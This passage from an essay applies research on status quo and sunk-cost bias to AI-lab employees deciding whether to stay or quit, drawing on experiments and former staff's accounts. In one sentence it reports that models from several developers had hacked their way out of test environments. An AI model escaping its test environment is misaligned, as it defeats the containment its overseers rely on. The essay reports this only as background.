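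Sunk costs can also make people turn down a bargain. Students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. If the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% said they would buy the press. If it had just spent the money on a different press, only 53% would, although the $10,000 press was better than their current one by the same proportion in both cases. Some of them explained that they already had a good, new, expensive press. Someone who has recently finished long training for their current role might turn down a better role for the same reason.

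One of the paper's best-known examples is less convincing. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the expensive trip. In a later version, the students imagined that they had won their choice of trip from a radio station and had paid nothing. Still, 44 of 86 chose the expensive one. Sunk costs cannot explain a preference for the more expensive of two free trips. Some students may have doubted that they would enjoy the cheaper trip more, since it was worth half as much.

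Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias*, observe that studies using imaginary scenarios strongly support the sunk cost bias, while the few that pay people according to their choices are inconclusive. Their own laboratory experiment, reported in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, did not find the standard bias. Participants made an initial investment and then decided whether to put more money into the project.

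Across about a hundred pooled results from studies up to 2013, the average sunk-cost effect is roughly half a standard deviation. At that size, the typical person with high sunk costs leans further towards continuing than about 69% of people with low ones. Many of the results come from imaginary scenarios, and some of the studies also measured other reasons for continuing. In the pooled results, the effect faded with time for things people had already paid for, such as tickets, but for projects that still needed investment, which are more like a career, it was stronger after a long delay.

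Most of these experiments used money, while an employee's sunk costs are largely years of work. Some researchers have thought that people ignore lost time more easily than lost money. *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker* (Chambers, 2023) assesses a large replication of that idea and, as its title indicates, finds the evidence mixed. Employees would be unwise to assume either that six years of work must be distorting their judgment or that it can't be.

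### Whether a different question gets a different answer

Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in, and many philosophers infer that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. But plugging in also means giving up the life they already have, so their starting point may determine their answer.

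*If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (De Brigard, 2010) reversed the experience machine thought experiment. Students read that they had been living in the machine by mistake and could now leave. When the story gave no details of their real life, close to half chose to stay. If people refused to enter the machine only because they value reality, far more students should have wanted to leave.

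The students who stayed were not necessarily biased. In the reversed story, everyone they know and everything they remember doing is inside the machine, and a person may reasonably be attached to that life. De Brigard also varied the life outside. Most students stayed when they would have woken up in a high-security prison, and about half stayed when they would have woken up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Their choices depended on what they would gain or lose as well as on where they started.

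Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the status quo altogether. Students read about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half of his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and now had to choose one for good. Almost all his best experiences had come from the machine. A small majority thought the machine would be the better choice for him, although a large majority had refused it for themselves in a version closer to Nozick's.

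The shift is striking, but Weijers changed several things at once. Participants were judging for a stranger instead of themselves, the stranger had no single status quo, and the question was what would be best for him. People may give up contact with reality more readily on a stranger's behalf than on their own. The same problem arises when an employee imagines advising a stranger, because a different answer may come from caring less about the stranger's losses.

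Arkes and Blumer got a cleaner measure of how much distance helps by rewriting their plane story to be about a company called Acme instead of the student's own company. The share who would finish the plane fell significantly, from 85% to 64%, but only 5% thought Acme should start such a plane from nothing. Judging for somebody else therefore removed some of the sunk-cost effect but left most of it. For an employee, this suggests that imagining a successor who inherits the project may be less useful than asking whether anybody should begin it today.

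Knowing about the bias seems to help even less. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 students on an economics course who had learned about sunk costs that semester, and their own professor handed out the forms. About a third chose the expensive trip, the same proportion as among psychology students who had or had not studied economics. The ski trip is a flawed measure, for the reason given above, but the pooled studies also show no significant reduction in the bias among people who are familiar with economic decisions. Someone at an AI developer who can define a sunk cost may therefore still be prone to the bias.

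The order in which people think of reasons may matter more. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, used mugs to look for the cause of the endowment effect. They proposed that people ask themselves a series of questions, and that answering the early ones makes answers to the later ones harder to recall. Owners think first of reasons to keep the mug, so they come up with fewer reasons to take the money than non-owners, who think of the money first.

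When the experimenters had people list their reasons in the opposite order, owners no longer priced the mug higher than non-owners did. Changing the order alone also produced a similar price difference among non-owners.

This is probably the most practical result for somebody deciding whether to stay, because it changes what the person does and doesn't require them to pretend. An employee would normally start with reasons for staying, so they could list the reasons for leaving first. But the order can also create a preference, so this may tilt the answer towards leaving. It would be better to make the list twice, some days apart, and start with a different side each time. If the conclusion changes with the order, the employee does not yet have a settled view.

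### Managers who inherit a project

Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention a classroom exercise that comes close to Grove's question about what a new chief executive would do. Half the class decided whether to launch a product, and over 90% chose to launch it. They then learned that the results after a year were poor, and about 60% chose to keep investing. The other half received the same bad news about a product that a different group of managers had launched, and only about 35% of them chose to keep investing.

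The obvious explanation is responsibility for the original decision, and an older experiment also points to it. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw found that business students put more money into a failing option when they had chosen it themselves. But Michał Białek and colleagues reported a failed replication in 2021, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only partial support.

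Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput looked for the same pattern in real companies. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Bad loans did not predict that managers would leave, which makes it less likely that the banks had dismissed them over loans that were about to fail anyway.

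New managers seem to have recognised losses that their predecessors had put off recognising. But they weren't randomly assigned to banks, and they had a selfish reason to act quickly, because a loan written off in their first months looks like the previous manager's mistake, while one that fails three years later looks like their own. They may therefore have written off some loans that were worth keeping.

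Even if every write-off was correct, the people making them were real successors. An employee who asks what a successor would do is still the person who made the original decision, with the same reputation to protect. Grove and Moore did act on their answer, but their company was visibly losing money. An employee whose work may be contributing to a distant catastrophe has no quarterly figures that would reveal a mistake.

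### Letting a coin decide

The economist Steven Levitt ran an experiment that more closely resembles the decision to resign. *Heads or Tails* (2021) describes a website for people who could not decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. The site flipped a virtual coin and showed them an instruction either to make the change or to keep things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

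Tossing a coin avoids a problem with most comparisons of people who quit and people who stay. Those who quit may have had worse jobs, more savings or a more cheerful temperament, and any of these could affect how happy they are later. The result of a fair coin toss doesn't depend on these things. With enough people, those whose toss came up "change" and those whose toss came up "stay" will be alike on average, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the toss.

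Participants were free to ignore the coin toss, and many did. Comparing those who changed with those who stayed would therefore bring back the original problem, because people had partly chosen their own group. Levitt avoided this by comparing everyone assigned to change with everyone assigned to stay, whatever they then did. The group assigned to change was much more likely to do so and was happier six months later.

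To see how that comparison gives the effect of quitting, suppose 55% of people quit when the coin lands on "quit" and 45% quit when it lands on "stay". Suppose also that people whose coin landed on "quit" are on average 0.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. The coin changed the decisions of only 10% of people. If it affected happiness only through those decisions, quitting must have raised those people's happiness by an average of 0.2 divided by 0.1, or two points.

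The result applies only to people whom a coin could sway, so it provides little evidence about someone who is sure that they should stay. It may be quite informative for an employee who has been evenly torn for a year and has stayed by default, since such employees are the ones who would consult a coin.

Missing replies are a more serious problem. People dropped out of the study after the coin toss, so randomisation no longer ensured that the remaining groups were alike. If people who regretted quitting were too embarrassed to answer the survey, quitting would look better than it was. It would look worse than it was if people who were happy they had quit were less inclined to reply.

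Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about major changes, as status quo bias would predict. But happiness is the wrong measure for an employee whose main concern is the danger of the work. A safety researcher might sleep better after resigning while the models they used to test are released with more faults, or might stay, feel wretched and prevent a disaster. The study can help an employee decide how much weight to give their fear of leaving, but not whether leaving would make other people safer.

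Unlike a thought experiment, the coin also gave people a direct instruction and perhaps somebody to blame. Their willingness to follow it is no evidence that they would have changed their lives after imagining themselves between jobs.

### From a different answer to a better decision

None of these studies tested whether people who apply the reversal test or the entry question to their own job decide better than people who do not. The 26% of students who took the West Coast post in the neutral version saw only a choice between two offers, so they did not have to disregard a job they already held. Applying their result to an employee assumes that someone with a real job can imagine the neutral version well enough to answer as these students did.

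Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the descriptions counted the people who would be saved, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200. When the descriptions counted deaths, only 22% preferred the same programme. The wording must have influenced many of the answers, but a change of answer doesn't show which answer is correct.

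Removing the status quo from a question can make the answer less useful. In blind tastings in the 1980s, Coca-Cola's own customers preferred a sweeter recipe by a large margin. The company replaced the old drink, and customers objected. Once both were on sale, the old recipe sold three times as well as the new one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to status quo bias, but the blind tastings still failed to predict what people would want when they knew what they were drinking. An entry question that leaves out an employee's loyalty to their team might fail in the same way, unless that loyalty is itself the mistake.

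Researchers can also easily confuse removing a bias with pushing people in the opposite direction. Suppose a hundred employees all intend to stay, and half of them would do more good elsewhere. If being asked a question leads forty of them to leave, regardless of which half they are in, the result will be, on average, twenty good resignations and twenty bad ones. A researcher who counted only changes of mind would call this a success, although on average the number of people in the right place would not have changed.

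A fair test would therefore need cases where staying is right as well as cases where it is wrong. In the lab, researchers could assign half the participants to the better of two paid tasks and half to the worse, then let everyone switch. Before the choice, they could ask a random half of each group the entry question. If the question works, people asked it should leave the worse task more often than people who weren't, and most of those with the better task should still keep it.

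A trial with real employees would be much harder. Suppose 10% of worried employees would normally resign within a year, and the entry question raised this to 15%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 700 employees in each group, all willing to let someone track their decision. Even if the trial showed that the question makes people more likely to resign, the researchers would still have to judge, one person at a time, whether the additional resignations had reduced the danger.

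## Whether an insider can answer as an outsider would

A neutral version of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's question about teaching posts could remove the influence of the starting point, because every student read the same facts. An employee can try to do the same by asking whether they would take the job if they didn't already have it, but they still have the beliefs, friends and loyalties they formed over years at the company.

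If the job has distorted those beliefs, asking the entry question will not correct them. Suppose an employee thinks that rival companies are reckless, mainly because everyone on the team thinks so. This belief makes both staying and joining look right, so the employee answers "yes, I would join" and concludes that status quo bias is not the problem. That conclusion may be true even if the job is a bad one.

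### How one belief can decide the answer

A common argument for working at a careful AI developer is that somebody worse would otherwise lead. Suppose a year spent helping the company stay ahead does 1 unit more good than the employee's best alternative if the rivals are reckless, but 0.6 units less if they are about as careful as the company, because the work would then mostly speed up a race. The job is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance that the rivals are reckless above 37.5%.

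An outsider who puts that chance at 30% finds the job worse by 0.12 a year, while an insider who puts it at 80% finds it better by 0.68. Both calculations are correct. Imagining that they had been laid off, or had started only last month, doesn't change the insider's 80% estimate. Arkes and Blumer's plane experiment had a similar problem, since the students whose company had already invested also gave the plane a better chance of success.

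An employee could try to imagine having none of the beliefs they acquired on the job, but that would also exclude their inside knowledge. They learned both that knowledge and the company's opinion of its competitors from the same colleagues, often in the same meetings.

Some employees already held the belief when they joined. People apply to companies whose outlook they share, and companies prefer to hire such people. Someone who thought the rivals reckless before joining would have said yes as a real outsider too, and may have been wrong even then.

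All this weakens a "yes" much more than a "no". Suppose that 80% of well-informed outsiders would say yes when joining is right, and 30% when it is wrong. Insiders lean towards the company, so 90% of them say yes when joining is right and 70% when it is wrong. The table shows the probability that joining is right after each answer, assuming even odds beforehand.

| Who answers | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
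|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 73% | 22% |
| Insider | 56% | 25% |

An insider's "yes" is barely informative because most insiders would have said it anyway, but an insider's "no" is almost as informative as an outsider's. The reverse is true for an employee who has fallen out with the company and is biased against it.

### What Zarkesh saw after leaving

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and rose to lead a team that ran internal research infrastructure. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) says he resigned about three months before writing it, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He then had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI developers, people in AI safety and people in the media. He was surprised by how much his view changed, and some of the reservations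 that had led him to leave grew much stronger.

Zarkesh's explanation concerns what employees believe about rivals. Much of Anthropic's justification for building the most powerful models is that it does not trust anyone else to lead, so the better its employees think of OpenAI, the harder it becomes to justify their own work. People who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to suspect that their work does harm, which gives them a personal motive to think badly of competitors. Their colleagues are clever and well-meaning but have the same motive, so they are unlikely to point it out. Zarkesh was already questioning Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but did not fully appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until he had left.

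By his account, Anthropic's strategy also changed in stages. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. An employee who accepted each stage in turn may never have faced a strategy that looked very different from the previous year's. When answering the entry question, the employee judges today's company by their current standards, which may have changed along with it.

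It also helps to ask what one would have said in the first week if somebody had described the present strategy. This applies one's old standards to current facts, unlike asking whether one would join again knowing only what one knew then. The old standards may have been naive, but an employee who has dropped them should be able to name the argument that changed their mind.

It is hard to tell how much of Zarkesh's change of mind came from distance. Doubts will grow after a resignation whether the person has gained perspective or needs to feel that giving up a good job was right. The people he talked to were not a neutral sample, since employees of rival companies have reason to present their employers as trustworthy. Some of the evidence was also new. OpenAI had recently published closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which Zarkesh treats as a real act of good faith,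 and anyone still at Anthropic could have read that news too.

In his favour, Zarkesh does not write as if he needs Anthropic to be villainous. He gives it a great deal of credit for delaying its next major training run and for moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He also thinks there is a case for Anthropic that does not depend on a low opinion of its competitors.

### Eight former employees

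On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 retold them the next day in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026). One of the eight, Jeff Wu, spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. According to Wu, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so played down the most extreme risks, Anthropic stressed the risks and needed a story in which its competitors were evil, and both companies concluded that they should keep building.

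The staff of both companies work on similar systems, so if they were following the evidence, one might expect them to hold similar beliefs about AI. Wu describes different beliefs that lead to the same convenient conclusion, which makes it look as though the conclusion came first. But people also choose employers whose outlook they already share, and two sound arguments can support one conclusion. An employee can test whether their own conclusion came first by imagining that they had joined the rival and asking what they would now think of their present company.

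Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, used the phrase "moral debt" for a line of reasoning he kept hearing, in which the company gathers power now by building a technology it considers dangerous and makes up for it later by using that power for good. The company can postpone making up for it for as long as any competitor is still in the race. An outsider deciding whether to join would probably ask what good the company had done with its power so far, and an insider can ask the same question.

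Some of the attachment described in the interviews also seems to be emotional. One person compared leaving an AI developer to giving up citizenship. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nothing now, and asking who would protect him. Jacob Coxon, another interviewee, said that staying was a way to cope with feeling powerless, because someone who can watch the next model being developed feels involved and therefore a little safer. This comfort would tempt an imagined outsider to join just as it tempts an insider to stay, but it does not reduce the danger.

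These eight people left in different years and for different reasons, so they are not eight examples of the same bias. Some feared losing control of AI, some objected to military work, and some thought that research on unemployment would go better outside. According to 不懂经, they knew about the risks when they joined, but came to trust the companies and their leaders less. Working there had turned them against their employers, so the beliefs people form in a job do not always favour it.

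### Coxon's two decisions

Coxon faced a real entry decision in 2026. According to 不懂经, he had worked at OpenAI since 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May. He announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September (Huamani, 2026). Nolan dates the announcement to Monday, but Revkin (2026) reprinted it on the evening of the 8th in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, and it begins "I resigned from Anthropic today."

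In May, Coxon was about as close as anyone gets to the person the entry question describes. He knew the industry from working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and he had no years at Anthropic to protect. He accepted the job and quit four months later.

In 不懂经's retelling, a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the plans for the coming year led Coxon to his decision. Coxon recalled that some of those involved no longer counted on government regulation arriving in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had expected society as a whole to take superintelligence seriously once it came near. He had also begun to fear the next models, which he thought might soon come up with research ideas as good as his own.

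Coxon's "yes" in May need not have been biased. He may not have known the plans, which nobody outside could see. If so, four months of access improved his judgment more than a fresh start had, which is a good reason to let the entry question include what the employee knows today. But he was never a complete outsider, since he came to Anthropic after years at another AI developer and may have brought some of the industry's assumptions with him.

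Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh and Wu, also former Anthropic employees, likewise describe distrust of competitors as part of the company's case for continuing. The agreement is impressive, but the three accounts are not fully independent, because Zarkesh and Wu gave theirs after Coxon's announcement, which drew more than 115 million views within about a day.

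Coxon also gave up any financial interest in Anthropic's success by leaving before his first shares in the company vested. This makes it easy to believe he is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. His OpenAI shares might have been a reason to discount his criticism of Anthropic if he had not also criticized OpenAI. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

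### Joining with doubts

Thomas Kwa had similar worries but made the opposite move. In 2026 he left METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, for a job at OpenAI. He wanted to work out whether AI systems were about to start rapidly improving themselves, and to tell the world. He thought he could do this better at OpenAI, partly because METR was short of data.

The day before Kwa started at OpenAI, he published a list of opinions, including that the company lacked the strategic awareness to build superintelligence responsibly and that the world would be better off if it stopped training new models entirely. He would have refused many other roles at AI developers, and he thought that the average research engineer who wanted to do good should choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic.

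Kwa's decision is a counterexample to the idea that only insiders, with their absorbed loyalties, would say yes. An outsider with a low opinion of a company can still think that one particular role there is worth taking. The entry question should be about a specific role, because Kwa would have said no to most of the jobs he could have imagined at OpenAI.

Kwa also prepared for the possibility that the job would change his mind. He published his opinions early partly because he might later find them hard to express. He drafted conditions under which he should quit, and expected to leave or change teams if his team could not publish something meaningful within four to six months. He planned to keep talking to former colleagues and to people outside the industry. He liked the idea of a committee of friends who could press him to resign if they judged his work harmful, though he doubted it would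 work.

Several people in the field publicly told Kwa that he was making a mistake. Some feared that a good model of self-improvement would mainly show OpenAI how to speed it up. One critic was more worried that the evidence reaching Kwa would be skewed, because his new colleagues would tell him whenever his work had made something safer, while the teams using it to go faster would have little reason to mention it. His friends outside would see even less, so a committee of them would be judging from the same filtered evidence.

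Kwa replied that people with long-held views about AI risk could probably avoid corruption if they were careful. He thought AI developers employ many people who agree with them because those are the people who join. He listed some reasons to trust his own independence but admitted that he was not the best person to think of reasons against it, a limitation that applies to anyone who tests themselves for bias.

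Soon after starting, Kwa reported that urgent work would take most of his time for the next few weeks, and that he would put off deciding whether the original project was a good idea until he had consulted others. This may have been sensible, because he thought the urgent work was more clearly useful. But he would already be spending most days on something other than his main reason for joining. An employee in this position needs a written record of the original reason, because the new one will quickly feel natural.

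Other people say yes for reasons that have little to do with danger. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026, the same month as Coxon. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Andrej Karpathy?*, he expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative" and was excited to return to research. A short announcement seldom gives all of someone's reasons, but a real outsider may be thinking mostly about how interesting the work is, so copying their answer would not guarantee a better judgment about risk.

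### Staying with doubts

Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, backed Coxon's main warnings and kept his job. Nolan reported that Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour.

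Marks reports that senior staff at AI developers, who have often been there longest, worry more about AI than their junior colleagues. One would expect the opposite if working there made people complacent. Marks is not the only insider to voice doubts. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were "moving too fast".

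However, seeing the danger clearly does not protect an employee from the bias that Zarkesh describes. At a company that considers itself the most careful, the argument for staying is that AI is dangerous and that the company is more careful than other developers. An employee can be right about the danger and still think too well of their employer, or too badly of its competitors.

Some reasons to stay avoid this problem. If researchers can only nudge AI systems, somebody has to find better methods, and the models for which this matters most are inside the companies. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments, which makes the work more urgent. Zarkesh left, but he accepts another reason to stay. He thinks a company in a strong competitive position can influence the rest of the industry, and he credits Anthropic with setting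 important precedents on safety and transparency.

An employee can write out the case for staying without mentioning any competitor. If the case still convinces them, the objection about rivals barely affects it. If it no longer does, they may still be right to stay, because some rivals may be reckless. But in that case they need evidence about those rivals that did not come from their colleagues.

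### Who writes and who keeps quiet

People who leave and then write about it are unusual. Fortune (2025) cited a report that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Most people who leave a company never publish an explanation, and many probably left for a better offer.

Suppose 200 people leave, and 40 of them come to think they were biased while they worked there. If a quarter of those 40 write about it, but only one in forty of the other 160 writes anything, the public will read ten accounts that report bias and four that don't. About 70% of the published accounts would describe an experience that only 20% of the people who left had.

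Leavers may also have new interests to protect. According to 不懂经, Miles Brundage, once head of policy research at OpenAI, later founded an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The audits may be an excellent idea, but someone in that position has a professional reason to doubt that companies can check themselves. Leavers also lose access to new information, so a letter written three months after a resignation may describe a company that has since changed.

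The employees who remain are just as selected. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, predicts that worried insiders will gradually leave AI companies as more of them ask what they are doing there if they cannot reduce the danger. Every day, employees take it as evidence that so many thoughtful colleagues have chosen to stay, and these departures would distort that evidence.

Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 are seriously worried, and each year 30% of the worried and 10% of the others leave. After three years, about 14 worried people and 44 others remain, so the worried have fallen from 40% of the group to 24%. Nobody has changed their mind, but anyone looking around the office will think the concern has faded. New recruits could strengthen the effect, because everyone who thought the job too harmful to take has already turned it down.

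Data on moves between companies have a similar limit. The report that Fortune cited found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. These are real decisions by well-informed people about which company to join, and they are good evidence that engineers preferred Anthropic to its rivals at the time. But they provide very little evidence about whether any of the three was worth joining, because the figures leave out people who thought none of them was.

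### A more realistic outsider

An employee can consult a real outsider instead of imagining one. They can find a qualified person who turned down an offer from the company, write out that person's reasons, and ask them to correct the draft. If the first draft makes the person sound ignorant or timid, it probably needs rewriting.

The employee can then go through the disagreements one at a time. Some arise because the employee knows something the other person doesn't, such as how a model behaved in an internal test. Such facts belong in the answer to the entry question. If they are confidential, the employee can still consider whether hearing them would change the other person's mind. In other disagreements, both people know the same facts, but the employee judges the company more kindly. These judgments are the most likely to be a result of working there.

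The employee then answers the entry question again, using the outsider's judgments instead of their own. In the earlier example, replacing 80% with 30% changes the answer from yes to no. This doesn't mean the outsider is right, but the employee now knows that the answer depends on whether the chance of reckless rivals is above 37.5%, which is much easier to defend than a claim that it is 80%.

People who declined an offer have their own choice to justify, and they may have given up a lot of money by making it. It would be sensible to do the exercise with two or three of them and with someone who recently accepted an offer.

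Time away might help more than any of this. Zarkesh needed months and a great many conversations, so a two-week holiday with friends from work is unlikely to do much. Unpaid leave has an advantage over resignation, because someone who can still go back has less need to believe that leaving was right. It also gives people time to think, which can be scarce inside a developer. According to 不懂经, David Robinson, who led work on OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy moving from one release to the next that they had little time even to consider fundamental changes.

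An employee who cannot take leave can still test the belief that matters most by making forecasts. They might write down how likely a rival is, within the next six months, to delay its next model after a failed safety test or to let outside evaluators in, and then check what happened. If the rivals keep behaving better than forecast, 80% was probably too high. If they keep behaving worse, that counts against the judgment of the former colleagues who came to trust them.

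## Where the test gives no verdict

An employee may consult outsiders, list the reasons for leaving before the reasons for staying, and conclude that they would still take the job today. They can then drop the suspicion that they stay only because they are already there, but they may still be wrong to stay. Someone who underestimates the danger, or cares too much about working on famous models, would make the same mistake if they were applying for the job.

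Suppose 100 employees intend to stay, and 40 of them would do better to leave. Ten of the 40 have status quo bias, and the other 30 have made mistakes that an outsider could also make. Even a perfect test would identify only the ten. Of the 90 who pass, 30 would still be wrong to stay, so the share of mistaken stayers would fall from 40% to 33%.

That is a modest gain for a few hours' thought. If bias explained 30 of the 40 mistakes, the gain would be larger, and the share would fall to 14%. Nobody knows the real proportion at any AI developer.

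### When people disagree about the risk

The reversal test seems of little use between people who disagree deeply about risk, because each will end up with the belief they started with. This fits Clarke's view that the test has fewer uses than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

Suppose two engineers have the same job. Both think it is better than their best alternative by 1 unit of value a year if the company learns to align its models in time, and worse by 4 if it does not. They should therefore want the job only if the chance of failure is below 20%. The first engineer puts that chance at 10%, which makes the job better by 0.5 on average. The second puts it at 30%, which makes it worse by 0.5. The first would join and would stay, while the second would do neither. Both are consistent, so the test does not settle their disagreement.

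Asking about amounts of work doesn't help them either. The optimist might want more capabilities work and the pessimist less. Neither thinks the present amount is best, so neither has a coincidence to explain.

A person who takes the test alone should use the same estimate of the risk for every question, though two colleagues can reasonably hold different ones. An employee might use 30% when a friend asks whether to apply to the company, and 10% when thinking about their own work, so that joining looks bad and staying looks good. Unless the employee writes down the estimate behind each answer, they may attribute the difference to the trouble of changing jobs.

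So the test can still reveal an inconsistency within one person, though it doesn't show which estimate to keep. The employee could restore consistency by lowering 30% to 10%, which is the comfortable choice. Averaging the two estimates gives 20%, at which the two options are exactly equal. To choose an estimate, the employee has to return to the evidence about alignment, which the two engineers disagreed about.

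### When taking part is itself wrong

Some people think it is wrong to help impose a risk of catastrophe on others who have not agreed to it, even if their help makes the catastrophe slightly less likely. They would refuse to join an AI developer and would also think it wrong to stay at one. Because the two answers agree, bias has no difference to explain, and the test, which Bostrom and Ord designed for judgments about consequences, adds nothing.

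A safety researcher might believe that her work lowers the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9.9%. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average, which is a very strong reason to stay if she judges by consequences. Somebody who accepts the constraint may still think she should leave, much as many people would refuse to kill one innocent person to save several. She can't use the test to determine whether the constraint is correct, whether eight million lives would override it, or what counts as taking part. Training the models surely counts, but it is less clear whether running the payroll or owning shares does.

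The test is still useful to people who mix constraints with predictions. Nebel gives a case in which two strangers are drowning and someone could save both by taking a lifebuoy from their own mother, who would then drown. If only the number of deaths counts, taking the lifebuoy is better. Nebel suggests that the world might still be better if the person leaves the lifebuoy with their mother, because acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. People who judge acts purely by their results will reject this, since on their view an act is right only because its outcome is better.

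An employee who says "the world would be worse if I stayed" may therefore be counting the wrongness of staying as one of the bad results. They can check by imagining a stranger doing the same work with the same effects. If the world then seems better with the work than without it, their objection is to doing the work themselves. Testing for status quo bias will not refute that moral view.

Someone may also hold this view and keep the job anyway. Their judgment is clear, but they don't act on it. Sometimes they have an excuse, such as when their right to live in a country depends on the job and their child is halfway through medical treatment there. Most people would accept the risk of such a loss as a moral excuse for staying, but few would accept the loss of a second home as readily.

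The entry question can show whether the employee applies the excuse evenly. Would they excuse an outsider who took the job to get the same visa and treatment? If not, they should explain why losing these things matters more than failing to gain them. They may have a good answer, because interrupting a child's treatment can do more harm than never having started it in that country. But even a parent who applies the excuse evenly still has to decide the ethical question of how much danger to strangers the treatment can justify.

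### Promises and unfinished work

The outsider in the entry question has made no promises to anyone at the company, but an employee may have persuaded a junior researcher to join by offering to supervise them for a year. That promise gives the researcher a claim on the employee, which the researcher can choose to give up. It is therefore different from a sunk cost, such as six years spent on the wrong method, which nobody can undo.

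One way for an employee to tell loyalty from regret is to name the person who would have a fair complaint if they left, and then ask that person. A junior researcher, for example, may say that three months' notice and an introduction to another supervisor would be fine. If the employee cannot name anyone, they may be describing their own regret as loyalty.

A half-finished project is different again, because it may involve no promise. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, describes cases in which the past matters only for what it implies about the future. Someone considering a lower-paid job should remember their mortgage, because they will still have to make the payments. Someone whose diets have always failed should expect the next one to fail too, unless they do something quite different. Past work on a project can matter in the same way, by changing how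 much the remaining work will achieve.

Suppose a new safety test takes twelve months to build and does 12 units of good, but only once it is finished. Whoever builds it could instead do 2 units of good a month elsewhere. An outsider should not start on the test, because it would yield only 1 unit per month of work. An employee who has already worked on it for nine months can get all 12 units in the next three, or 4 units a month, so they should finish it. A newcomer who took over the project after nine months should also finish it, even though they would have no past effort of their own to protect.

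Being nearly finished is a reason to continue only if the finished product will be worth having, which the plane in Arkes and Blumer's experiment would not have been. The calculation also depends on a realistic estimate of the time left. If the last three months of work take eight, the employee will have done 1.5 units a month and would have done more good by leaving.

Commitments are easily abused as a reason to stay, because new ones tend to replace those that end. By the time the safety test is ready, the employee will probably have promised to help with the next one. Someone with serious doubts about staying could stop making promises that run beyond their next review. A promise to help with something gravely wrong also binds much less than a promise to check a colleague's work, if it binds at all. If an engineer agreed to deliver a more efficient training method and now thinks it would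 be disastrous, he has a stronger duty to explain himself to his team and hand over his work properly than to deliver the method.

### Conserving what exists

Most discussions of status quo bias assume that a job deserves no extra weight just because a person already has it. Some philosophers think that existing things do deserve extra weight. The best-known defence of this view is a paper by G. A. Cohen. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to the collection that includes the paper, Cohen was prompted to write it by a proposal that his Oxford college, All Souls, accept outside funding.

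In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. In one of his examples, somebody destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks anyone who does this happily has treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty. If we care about the statue itself, we have a reason to keep it that the extra beauty doesn't cancel, though a large enough improvement might outweigh that reason. Cohen also thinks people can value a thing because of their own special relation to it, and that they should accept some things as given.

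A research team with rare habits of honesty could well be valuable in this way. But resigning from a team seldom destroys it, just as All Souls survives when a fellow leaves for another university. Cohen's argument about the statue therefore applies to a resignation only if the team would break up as a result. An employee's special relation to colleagues is more relevant, since leaving may end it.

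Cohen's principle also applies to humanity, which exists and is valuable, so on Cohen's view there is a reason to preserve it even if something better could replace it. An employee who fears that the work could kill everyone can hardly use the principle to defend keeping a pleasant team together, because it counts far more heavily against endangering humanity.

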